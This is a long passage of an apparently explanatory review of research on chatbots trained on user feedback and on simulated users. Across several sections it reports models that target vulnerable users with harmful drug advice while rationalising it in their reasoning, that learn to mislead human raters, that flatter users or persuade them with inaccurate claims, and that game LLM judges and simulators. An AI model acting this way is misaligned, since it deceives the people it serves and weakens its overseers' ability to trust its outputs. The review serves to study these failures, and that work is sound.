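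### Reasoning that justifies the rewarded reply

Williams and colleagues asked the policy trained with 10% gameable users to write its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying, which it had never done in training. This almost never changed the reply, even though writing out the facts could have helped the model recognise that heroin is dangerous. The reasoning usually justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, an effect they call RL-induced motivated reasoning, after the human habit of building arguments for a conclusion already reached.

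They again compared two versions of one user. Pedro had been off methamphetamine for three days and was considering taking a little to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the scratchpad contained a plan to present the drug as necessary and leave out its dangers. The stated reason was to help Pedro feel worthy and hopeful. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the scratchpad contained a plan to challenge his belief that he needed the drug.

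The notes in a more extreme test included a warning that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model advised against the drug in one of 20 attempts. In the others, it typically dismissed the doctors in its reasoning or misread the notes to mean that he would die without the drug. In most of the reasoning the researchers read, the model appealed to the user's wellbeing, and openly harmful motives were rare.

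These passages show that training on replies alone can distort the explanations a model gives, but they don't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone. Milder prompts produced only vague answers, so the researchers had to use what they call a very extreme prompt, in which they repeatedly asked the model to explain the motive behind its motive. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what determines a model's reply.

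*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, removed one of these limitations by having the model reason throughout training. It again used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and KTO, this time in five settings. In one, a second copy of the model rewarded compliance with harmful requests. In the other four, a simple check rewarded the policy for always recommending the safe option, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the delayed one.

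After training, each model received written principles that contradicted what it had learned. For example, a model trained to prefer delayed payoffs was told to choose immediate ones. All five models followed the principles less as training progressed, and their reasoning increasingly misinterpreted the principles to justify the choices they had been trained to make. One model justified writing a racist essay by claiming that it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. Such reasoning also made a small monitoring model more likely to approve replies that broke the principles.

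A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. Its score was within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 sampled cases. Each training run happened only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study is an extension of the earlier work, not an independent replication, because the two share a base model, method and author.

The results in the four payoff settings suggest that motivated reasoning can appear wherever training has rewarded one choice and the model is later instructed to make another, even if the task is harmless and there is no user who can be flattered. But these rewards were the same for everyone, so training did not favor treating users differently. Howe and Carroll leave open whether a model would learn to reason this way only with users who seem likely to reward it, and whether the effect would persist if only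 5% of the training data were problematic.

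## Does this happen with real people?

In the targeting experiments, simulated users rewarded bad advice because researchers had prompted them to. Experiments with people have examined whether training makes a model better at convincing human raters that wrong answers are right, whether people prefer replies that flatter or mislead them, and how much a conversation changes what they believe or do. In most of these experiments, the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour with a prompt, so the results show how people react to a flattering or persuasive chatbot, but not whether training on those reactions would produce one.

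### Wrong answers that sound right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning on two tasks and asked people to judge answers from before and after training. The results seemed to be direct evidence about human raters.

In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions, and the judges earned more when they were right.

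For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments and the other trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
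|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in share of answers approved** | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| **Wrong answers that judges approved** | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| **Judgements that were mistaken** | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the judges used the full three minutes both before and after training.

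The trained reading model made up statistics and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that could pass all the judges' tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the reading experiment because they wanted to build on it. Carroll had also worked on the targeting experiments, and the paper reporting them cited the reading result as support. The three noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers, and they looked for the reason in the code.

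The software cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored the question, the two answers and the argument without any of the story. Because the policy could rarely work out the right answer, and its reward didn't depend on doing so, training could only make the argument sound better.

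Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They switched to a newer model that could fit whole stories in its context, gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason in writing before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

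When they used the shortened stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly. The fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the lack of written reasoning, but they didn't test those two factors separately.

They did not re-run the setting behind the 41.0% and 65.1% figures, although its reward model also lacked the story. The programming result is less affected because the software cut short only about a third of the problem descriptions, though a limit on program length may have favoured dense code that is hard to check. They also didn't repeat the human judging, so it is unknown how often people would approve the corrected model's wrong answers.

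The original team defended the design when Chandna and colleagues contacted them. They argued that limited information is realistic, since people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long article, and that many companies have to shorten texts to save computing power. The point about hurried raters is fair and also applies to many chat users, but the paper's conclusion still doesn't follow, because training can't favour right answers that the policy has no way to find. The 2024 paper had also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text.

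The human measurements still show that arguments optimised against a program fooled real readers, because people accepted more wrong answers after the training even with the passage in front of them. The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training has this effect, but it fits the narrower claim that models become misleading when the reward depends on how an answer sounds and the grader cannot check whether it is true. The laptop owner who rates a repair before restarting the machine is in roughly the grader's position.

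Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in live products. They question how much it happens in standard training on annotators' ratings, which they say differs in important ways from user feedback. A developer can give annotators the source text and pay them for accuracy, but can't do the same for a user, such as a tenant asking about a deposit. Neither the original experiment nor the correction trained a policy on ratings from the people it was talking to. The general reward model was trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, but those users were rating other models' replies to other questions.

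### Do people prefer agreement?

The evidence about preference is stronger. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the readers.

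In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat each person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants who got the agreeing version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to make amends.

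The earlier example of the man who quarrelled with his sister depended on a chatbot being able to make someone surer of himself, and in this experiment a single conversation had that effect. But the experiment didn't test whether people who had become surer of themselves rated later sympathetic replies more highly. Training on total ratings would favour the bad advice only if they did.

In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants in the live chat also rated the agreeing version's quality 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants described the two versions as objective or fair about equally often. Users who think they got an impartial opinion have no reason to rate it lower for flattery.

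In the live comparison, the disagreeing model was told to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, in conflicts that the researchers had deliberately chosen to be ambiguous. A more tactful adviser might have scored better. However, the gaps in quality and intended reuse were just as large in the first imagined-dispute experiment, where the critical replies argued the forum readers' case in the same style as the flattering ones. For reuse, both experiments recorded only what participants said they would do, whereas Chai and Meta measured what their users did.

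*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) adds a baseline assistant to the comparison. Participants rated an objective version lower than the baseline for respect, satisfaction and trust. Average satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. But the baseline's ratings did not differ significantly from those of two sycophantic versions. If this holds more widely, users rate a frank assistant lower but don't give much higher ratings for more flattery than a default assistant already provides. Training on their feedback would then mostly discourage frankness, and would do less to increase flattery.

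Some people notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions about ChatGPT. Some users complained that its praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position, and about 1.3% of the discussions described a loss of trust. Others welcomed the support, and some used the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy. The study doesn't measure how common either reaction is among users in general, because people who post about flattery have already noticed it.

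People can find it hard to notice when a chatbot's replies are misleading them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies had much the same effect as confirming evidence, making people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

This can happen to a reasonable person. Suppose the rule allows any whole number, but someone suspects that it allows only even ones. If a helper offers 4, then 10, then 22, each example fits this guess and makes the person more confident. The number 7 would expose the mistake, but the helper never offers it. If the person then rates the helper, the rating will reflect that confidence, and a company that trains on the rating will reward the misleading examples.

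### Do people mark down a chatbot that misleads them?

Replies that agree with people can be correct, so a preference for agreement doesn't show how people rate replies that mislead them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Nearly 4,000 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

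The models could substantially raise belief in the conspiracy as well as lower it. Participants also rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and they trusted AI more afterward. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the misleading model.

The other results are more encouraging. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to take part. Debunking also produced more of the large changes in belief than promoting conspiracies did. Costello and colleagues did not train on any ratings, and people who are unsure about a theory may be easier to please with an exciting story than people who need a correct answer for work. Still, users did not reliably give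 lower ratings to a chatbot that was misleading them, so low ratings are not a dependable safeguard.

### Selecting replies for their effect on people

The experiment closest to feedback training used opinion change as the reward. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked almost 77,000 adults in the UK for their opinion on a political issue twice. In between, most of them talked to a language model instructed to argue for a set position. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 such conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction.

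With two open models, this selection increased the shift in opinions by 2.3 percentage points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as a much larger 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims across the two models fell by 2.2 points.

The team also trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This produced no significant gain in persuasion, and accuracy rose by 4.9 points. Selecting replies by their predicted effect on people, by contrast, reduced accuracy.

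The false claims seem to be a by-product. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and methods that produced more claims also tended to produce a larger share of wrong ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy dropped further but it was no more persuasive. This kind of reward could therefore make a policy less truthful even if lying did not increase the reward.

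Ordinary product updates can have larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later stages of training, but outsiders can't tell which part was responsible. Thumbs-up data doesn't explain it, because OpenAI added that data in a later update, which it withdrew in April 2025.

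Chat companies don't normally ask users for their opinions before and after a conversation, so they can't directly reward a model for changing those opinions. A thumbs-up rewards persuasion only if persuaded users give better ratings. In political conversation, agreeing with the user is often the easier way to get a thumbs-up, and arguing against the user's view may well lose it. In the experiment, fairly mild selection on human reactions was enough to make a small model more persuasive and less accurate, but this doesn't show that selecting for approval would have the same effect.

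Personal information made the models more persuasive by 0.43 points on average, much less than many people feared. The models knew a participant's views and, in some versions, their age, politics and other details. This is a reason to doubt that finely tailoring political arguments makes them much more persuasive. It is less relevant to the targeting experiments, where the policy used such details to choose whom to give bad advice.

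### From survey answers to money

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month after the chat. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters across almost 19,000 conversations. This held even when the humans chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

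The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

Telling people that a reply comes from an AI, or that the AI will try to persuade them, offers little protection. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. Removing the AI's instruction to persuade, while still letting it present relevant facts, did not detectably weaken it either. In the experiments on sycophantic advice, labelling a reply as written by an AI instead of a person did not significantly change how far it shifted people's judgement of the dispute.

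### What happens over weeks

Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to discuss an issue for several minutes, whereas chatbot users choose their own topics, and few ask to debate tax policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this difference matters by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks.

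One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the researchers' finer measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert argument.

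Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues more broadly that campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to superhuman persuaders, yet there is no evidence of large effects outside the laboratory. This lack of evidence is a fair challenge to predictions based on laboratory results, but it tells us much less about private advice. If a chatbot talked thousands of people out of apologising to a relative, election analysts would not detect it.

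Another difference from feedback training is that the covert chatbot in the eight-week study argued against people's existing beliefs, whereas a policy trained on approval would be more likely to support them. It would also be more likely to do so on subjects that users raise themselves. Someone in a family quarrel may mention it every evening, so the limit that made covert political argument so ineffective may hardly apply.

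The longest study of personal advice among these experiments lasted three weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including a census-representative American sample who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with an AI. The sycophantic version consistently made them feel good in the moment, but it did not increase their intellectual humility or their sense of connection to the people in their lives, both of which support from other people typically increases. It also changed how they approached those relationships, and they came to find talking to people more effortful and less satisfying.

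A thumbs-up at the end of each chat would have recorded only that the user felt good. A company could detect any other effects by asking the same users about their friends and families a few weeks later, but it would then have to work out which of dozens of conversations had caused them.

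## What goes wrong when the user is simulated?

Developers can't run a study with thousands of people after every training update, so they often use simulated users instead. A simulated user writes the user's next message and may also rate the conversation.

A simulator can both play the user and rate the policy's replies, and the policy can exploit either job. If the simulator's messages are predictable, the policy can learn wording that gets it to reveal more or object less than a person would, which makes the task easier. If its ratings are biased, the policy can learn replies that score well without being good. Many developers have one model play the user and another model, or a check on the outcome, supply the reward. The policy then gains nothing directly from pleasing the simulated user, but that user's messages still affect how hard the task is.

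### Two simulators for a restaurant guide

Policies exploited simulated users well before large language models were used as the simulators. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) compared two simulators for training a spoken restaurant guide. One followed hand-written rules and kept a list of things the customer still had to say. The other was a small neural network trained on 1,609 dialogues between real users and an earlier system. The team trained five policies with each simulator, using 4,000 dialogues per policy, and then tested all ten with both simulators. They also tested two policies from each group with people recruited online.

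| Simulator used in training | Success with the rule-based simulator | Success with the learned simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based** | 99.5% | 45.5% | 88.5% and 90.0% |
| **Learned from dialogues** | 94.0% | 96.6% | 91.8% and 93.4% |

Policies trained with the rule-based simulator almost never failed with it, but they failed more than half the time with the learned one. Testing them only with the training simulator would have missed these failures. Part of the drop in performance may occur because the learned simulator writes sentences that the system has to interpret, while the rule-based one sends ready-made codes, such as a request for a phone number.

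With people, the same kind of policy succeeded about 89% of the time, so the 45.5% was a poor forecast of real performance. The human test was easier in one respect, because every request was achievable, whereas simulated customers sometimes had to change their minds when no restaurant matched. The participants also judged success themselves, and some may have said yes out of politeness. The learned simulator correctly predicted which group of policies would do better with people, but the difference was only about three percentage points, which is borderline evidence with 500 human dialogues per group.

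Policies could still exploit the second simulator, even though it had learned from human dialogues. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training dialogues, the policies trained with it became slightly more successful when tested on it, rising from 95.4% to 96.6%, but their success with the rule-based simulator fell from 97.3% to 94.0%. All five policies showed this drop, and Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that they had learned to exploit the shortcomings of the simulator they were trained with.

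### A correct database is not enough

Like the restaurant policies, the language model in a more recent experiment at the Chinese company Baidu was rewarded for completing the task. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) train customer-service agents on tasks such as booking business travel under a company's expense rules. A simulated customer explains what is needed, and the agent changes records in a database. The reward depends on how close the database gets to the correct final version, not on any rating from the simulated customer. If the database starts with six differences from that version and the agent's actions leave two, the agent is two thirds of the way there. The agent loses points for actions that break a rule.

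The experiment compared the same simulator, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0.1, the simulated customer responds to a given message in nearly the same way every time, while at 1.0 its responses vary much more.

During training, the agent with the low-temperature customer earned a higher reward and learned faster than the agent with the more varied customer. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on a public benchmark with a different model, GPT-4.1, playing the customer. On retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. Its score stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. The second agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or rose, and eventually overtook the first agent's.

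A policy can learn to exploit a simulated user even when the database check that rewards it is always accurate. Suppose the agent learns to begin with "Please list every detail, including your second choice." The simulator works from a written description of the task, so it responds with most of that description. The agent then makes the correct booking, and the check correctly records a success. A customer who has only half decided where to go can't answer like that, and the agent has had little practice at drawing out the details. An objective reward keeps the policy from getting credit for a wrong booking, but it doesn't show whether a right one depended on an unusually helpful customer.

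Zeng and colleagues infer the exploit from the training and test curves. The higher training reward alone would be weak evidence, because a predictable partner is also easier to learn from. Easier learning is a much poorer explanation for the decline with GPT-4.1, because further training made the agent worse with that customer but no worse with the other. Both customers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how much either agent would have lost with people.

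### Why small errors add up

An unrealistic message early in a conversation also changes everything that follows. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on the damage. After the same conversation so far, a real user and a simulator each have some probability of sending any given message. Adding up the absolute differences between those probabilities gives a number from 0, for a perfect simulator, to 2. Let δ_i be the average of that number at turn *i*, counting from 0. For a conversation of *H* turns,

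$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here *J* is a policy's expected total reward, with real users or with the simulator, and *R*_max is the largest reward possible in one turn. The factor *H* − *i* appears because a wrong message at turn *i* can affect the reward at that turn and every later one. If the error is δ at every turn, the sum equals δ*H*(*H* + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a long conversation roughly quadruples the limit.

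Suppose δ is 0.1 and each turn earns between 0 and 1 point. The simulated total can then be wrong by at most 1.5 points out of 5 in a five-turn conversation, and by at most 5.5 out of 10 in a ten-turn one. At 20 turns the limit is 21 points, which is more than the maximum possible total of 20, so it no longer constrains the error. These limits are worst cases, and real errors will often do less harm, for instance when the user returns to the original request two turns later. Still, good results in short simulated conversations offer little assurance about long ones.

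The same team describes two faults in simulators that consist only of a prompted language model. The simulated users have the correct answer so that they can check the policy's work, but they tend either to accept wrong answers or to reveal the right one. Training with such a simulator raised a small model's accuracy on maths tutoring from 82.3% to 89.3%. On document editing, it lowered the score, which measures overlap with the wording of a target document, from 32.2 to 26.1. In both tasks the reward compared the final result with a reference, so this is a second case in which an outside check did not make up for a lenient user.

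Fine-tuning the simulator on better conversations raised the two results to 91.5% and 34.6. Wang and colleagues describe this as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but the conversations came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. The experiment shows that the choice of simulator can determine whether training helps or harms, but it does not show that the better simulator behaved more like a person.

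### Fooling the judge

When there is no outcome to check, developers often ask a language model to rate the conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) documented what happens when a model is trained hard to score well with such a judge. They trained a simulator to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge compared each prediction with the person's actual line and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information.

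During training, the judge's scores rose steadily to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 if the model reasoned before replying, but the model became worse at its real task. The log-probability it gave to what people actually said fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. The original model's replies won 36.5% of blind comparisons with the real lines, while the judge-trained models' replies won none.

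The researchers found several ways in which the models had raised their scores:

- writing extremely long replies
- reaffirming details that nobody had questioned
- asking unnecessary clarifying questions
- putting alternative replies in brackets
- copying recent lines word for word

The brackets work like giving two answers in the hope that either will be accepted. Filters and a reward for appropriate length stopped some of the simpler tricks, but new ones appeared.

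Gandhi and colleagues had checked the judge before training. Scores from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 on the two criteria, and the small judge used in training agreed with Opus to a similar degree. But those checks used ordinary replies, and training produces unusual ones, so a judge can pass the check and still be easy to fool. The tricks worked less well on Opus, but the team couldn't afford to train against it. Tricks that developed against a weak judge are little evidence of which ones training would have found against a strong one.

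### Do simulated gains carry over to people?

Suh and colleagues tested this directly by training the same small assistant with different simulated users and having people choose between the resulting assistants. The simplest simulator was a language model told to act like a person and not give too much detail. Another was the same model trained on messages from real users in WildChat. The judges, scoring rules and training method stayed the same, so only the source of the user's messages differed.

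In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person chatted with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, picking the better reply at each turn and continuing from it. The judges' scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on human messages | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
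|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| **Trained with the role-playing simulator** | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| **Trained with the simulator based on human messages** | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 20 points higher with that simulator after training, but people showed no clear preference for it over the untrained version. They preferred it 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so a small improvement or loss remains possible. The other assistant beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time and the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time, both statistically significant results.

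Testing with the more realistic simulator would have given some warning, since the first assistant's gain shrank from 20 points to 12. But 12 points still looks like a clear improvement, and people reported none. This difference may be partly because people did only writing tasks, while the simulated conversations covered everything in WildChat. On a separate benchmark built from real requests, the simulator based on human messages helped most with creative writing, role-play and editing. It made no significant difference in maths or coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong whatever the user says next.

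The study has other limits. The assistants had only 3 billion parameters, and of the three role-playing simulators, people tried only the assistant trained with the simplest. The most elaborate simulator started from real opening messages and gave each simulated user a trait such as impatience. On the benchmark, its assistant beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the simplest simulator and 68.4% for the one trained on human messages. Participants reported only which reply they preferred, so a win rate of 58% shows that more of the approval carried over to people, but not that the assistant had become more truthful or safer.

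### An easier customer than a real one

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people. In the study, 451 participants played the customer in τ-bench, a standard benchmark of airline and retail service tasks. Each participant received the written instructions that a simulator would normally get and talked to the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. Thirty-one simulators then played the customer in the same 165 tasks.

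One of the simulators, GPT-4o, shows how the behaviour differed:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| **Polite** | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| **Expressing uncertainty** | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| **Switching to a different approach** | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators tend to give a name, an email address and an order number straight away, while a person might start by saying they need help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people sometimes complained that it was ridiculous, but simulators more often responded by politely trying another approach. The counts are approximate because they come from word lists and text patterns, and they cover all messages, not only those that followed a mistake.

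These habits made the tasks easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. An agent trained this way gets little practice with the vague, impatient or annoyed customers it will meet in real use.

The simulators also rated the agent's service more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall score was too high by 18% of the scale. It was also more willing than people to use the agent again, but slightly stricter about whether the task was done.

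Generous ratings don't necessarily distort training. Under GRPO, for example, adding a point to every score changes nothing, because only the differences between attempts count. If people would give two replies a 3 and a 4, a simulator that gives them a 4 and a 5 has the same effect on training. Uneven generosity does cause problems, because the policy can learn to write the replies the simulator overrates most. Generosity also causes problems when scores reach the top of the scale, since a simulator that gives both replies a 5 no longer distinguishes between them. Zhou and colleagues measured how far ratings were off on average, which doesn't show how uneven the errors were across replies to the same customer.

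The benchmark's own check on the database didn't match people's judgements well either. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check gives no separate credit to an agent that correctly refuses a request the rules forbid, and it can reject a valid alternative solution. People may be wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record, and known errors in the benchmark may explain others. Even if the reward excludes the simulated user's opinion, the developer still has to decide what counts as success.

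### Making simulated users more varied

Raising the temperature was the simplest fix, and it helped in the Baidu experiment, but it mainly varies the wording. A simulated customer might phrase a request in ten ways without ever getting annoyed, so the policy would get no practice with annoyed customers.

Written personalities can add different kinds of behaviour to a simulator, as in the benchmark results for impatient simulated users, but they can also make it less realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found between simulated and real users, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the simulator's overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from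 its success rates with people.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) builds difficult behaviour into the simulator's training. The researchers identified 13 patterns in real conversations, such as judging an answer by criteria the user never mentions, gradually changing the requirements, and not cooperating when asked for clarification. They also trained the simulator on people's accounts of why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, because ordinary chat logs don't include this information.

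They then trained agents in eight environments, either with this simulator or with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and tested them with nine simulators that neither agent had seen in training. The agent trained with *MIMESIS* did better with all nine. Testing on unseen simulators is a good way to catch a policy that has overfitted to one simulator, but it works less well for faults that the simulators share. If all nine are more patient than people, an agent that would frustrate people could still pass every test.

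Phan and colleagues also checked how hard the simulators made the tasks. Their GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks with simulators made from three leading commercial models. With every purpose-built simulator, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the figure for human users, 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues measured the same rate with a GPT-5.2 agent. If the human figure comes from that earlier experiment, some of the difference reflects a better agent rather than easier simulated users.

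### Training on what people wrote

Training simulators on human messages has the best evidence of the repairs here, because it is the only one supported by people's choices between trained assistants. It also works better with larger simulators. When Suh and colleagues trained simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on human messages, the resulting assistants beat the untrained one on the benchmark 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, respectively. Using larger models for role-play brought no significant gain, perhaps because a more capable model writes more fluently but no more like a person.

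The comparison with 451 people seems to contradict this. Its four simulators that had been fine-tuned to behave like users or characters scored only 46.9 to 67.2 for resemblance, below the best prompted models. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, although it had learned from WildChat in much the same way as the simulator that worked for Suh and colleagues. The most likely explanation, which Zhou and colleagues also give, is that these small models struggled to follow detailed instructions about flights and refunds. A simulator that is good for practising open-ended writing can therefore be poor for practising customer service, and a developer needs human conversations from the same kind of product to check whether it is suitable.

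A simulator trained on old conversations learns how people responded to older models. WildChat's first million chats, for example, date from April 2023 to May 2024 and involve OpenAI's models of that time. When a new policy develops habits that those models never had, the simulator has to extrapolate how people would react, and its predictions are least reliable where a new exploit would appear. Suh and colleagues found, encouragingly, that their assistant also did well with a simulator trained on later conversations with other models, but they too warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the policy changes.

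### Rewarding realism

Simulated users trained by imitation also tend to wander off the task or stop too early. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, using one reward for conveying the whole request and another for sounding natural. For the second, they trained a detector to distinguish real users' messages from simulated ones and rewarded the simulator when the detector classified its messages as real.

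With a fixed detector, the simulator earned the maximum reward for naturalness after only 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. This fooled that detector, but people don't write that way. The researchers therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on a mix of the simulator's latest and earlier conversations, so that a trick stopped working soon after it appeared.

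They compared this with other ways of rewarding naturalness. A conversation passed their final test if at least one of three separate detectors classified it as more likely real than not.

| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| **Detector retrained every 25 steps** | 71.8% |
| **None** | 42.0% |
| **Language model choosing between a real and a simulated conversation** | 24.5% |
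| **Language model scoring from 1 to 5** | 14.0% |
| **Detector trained once** | 11.3% |

Three of the four realism rewards did worse than no realism reward. A developer who adds a plausible-looking realism judge could easily end up with a less realistic simulator and miss the problem because the judge's scores would be rising.

The retrained detector is clearly the best option in the table, but it mostly helped by keeping the simulator natural while the simulator learned to stay on task. Before reinforcement learning, 68.2% of conversations already passed. Results on a stricter measure got worse. Gul and colleagues trained a fresh detector to recognise one particular simulator, and it gave that simulator's conversations an average 25.3% chance of being real before reinforcement learning and 9.4% afterwards, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. The final simulator had become better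 at passing general tests, but it had also developed distinctive patterns that a specialised detector could detect, and a policy trained with it might learn to use them.

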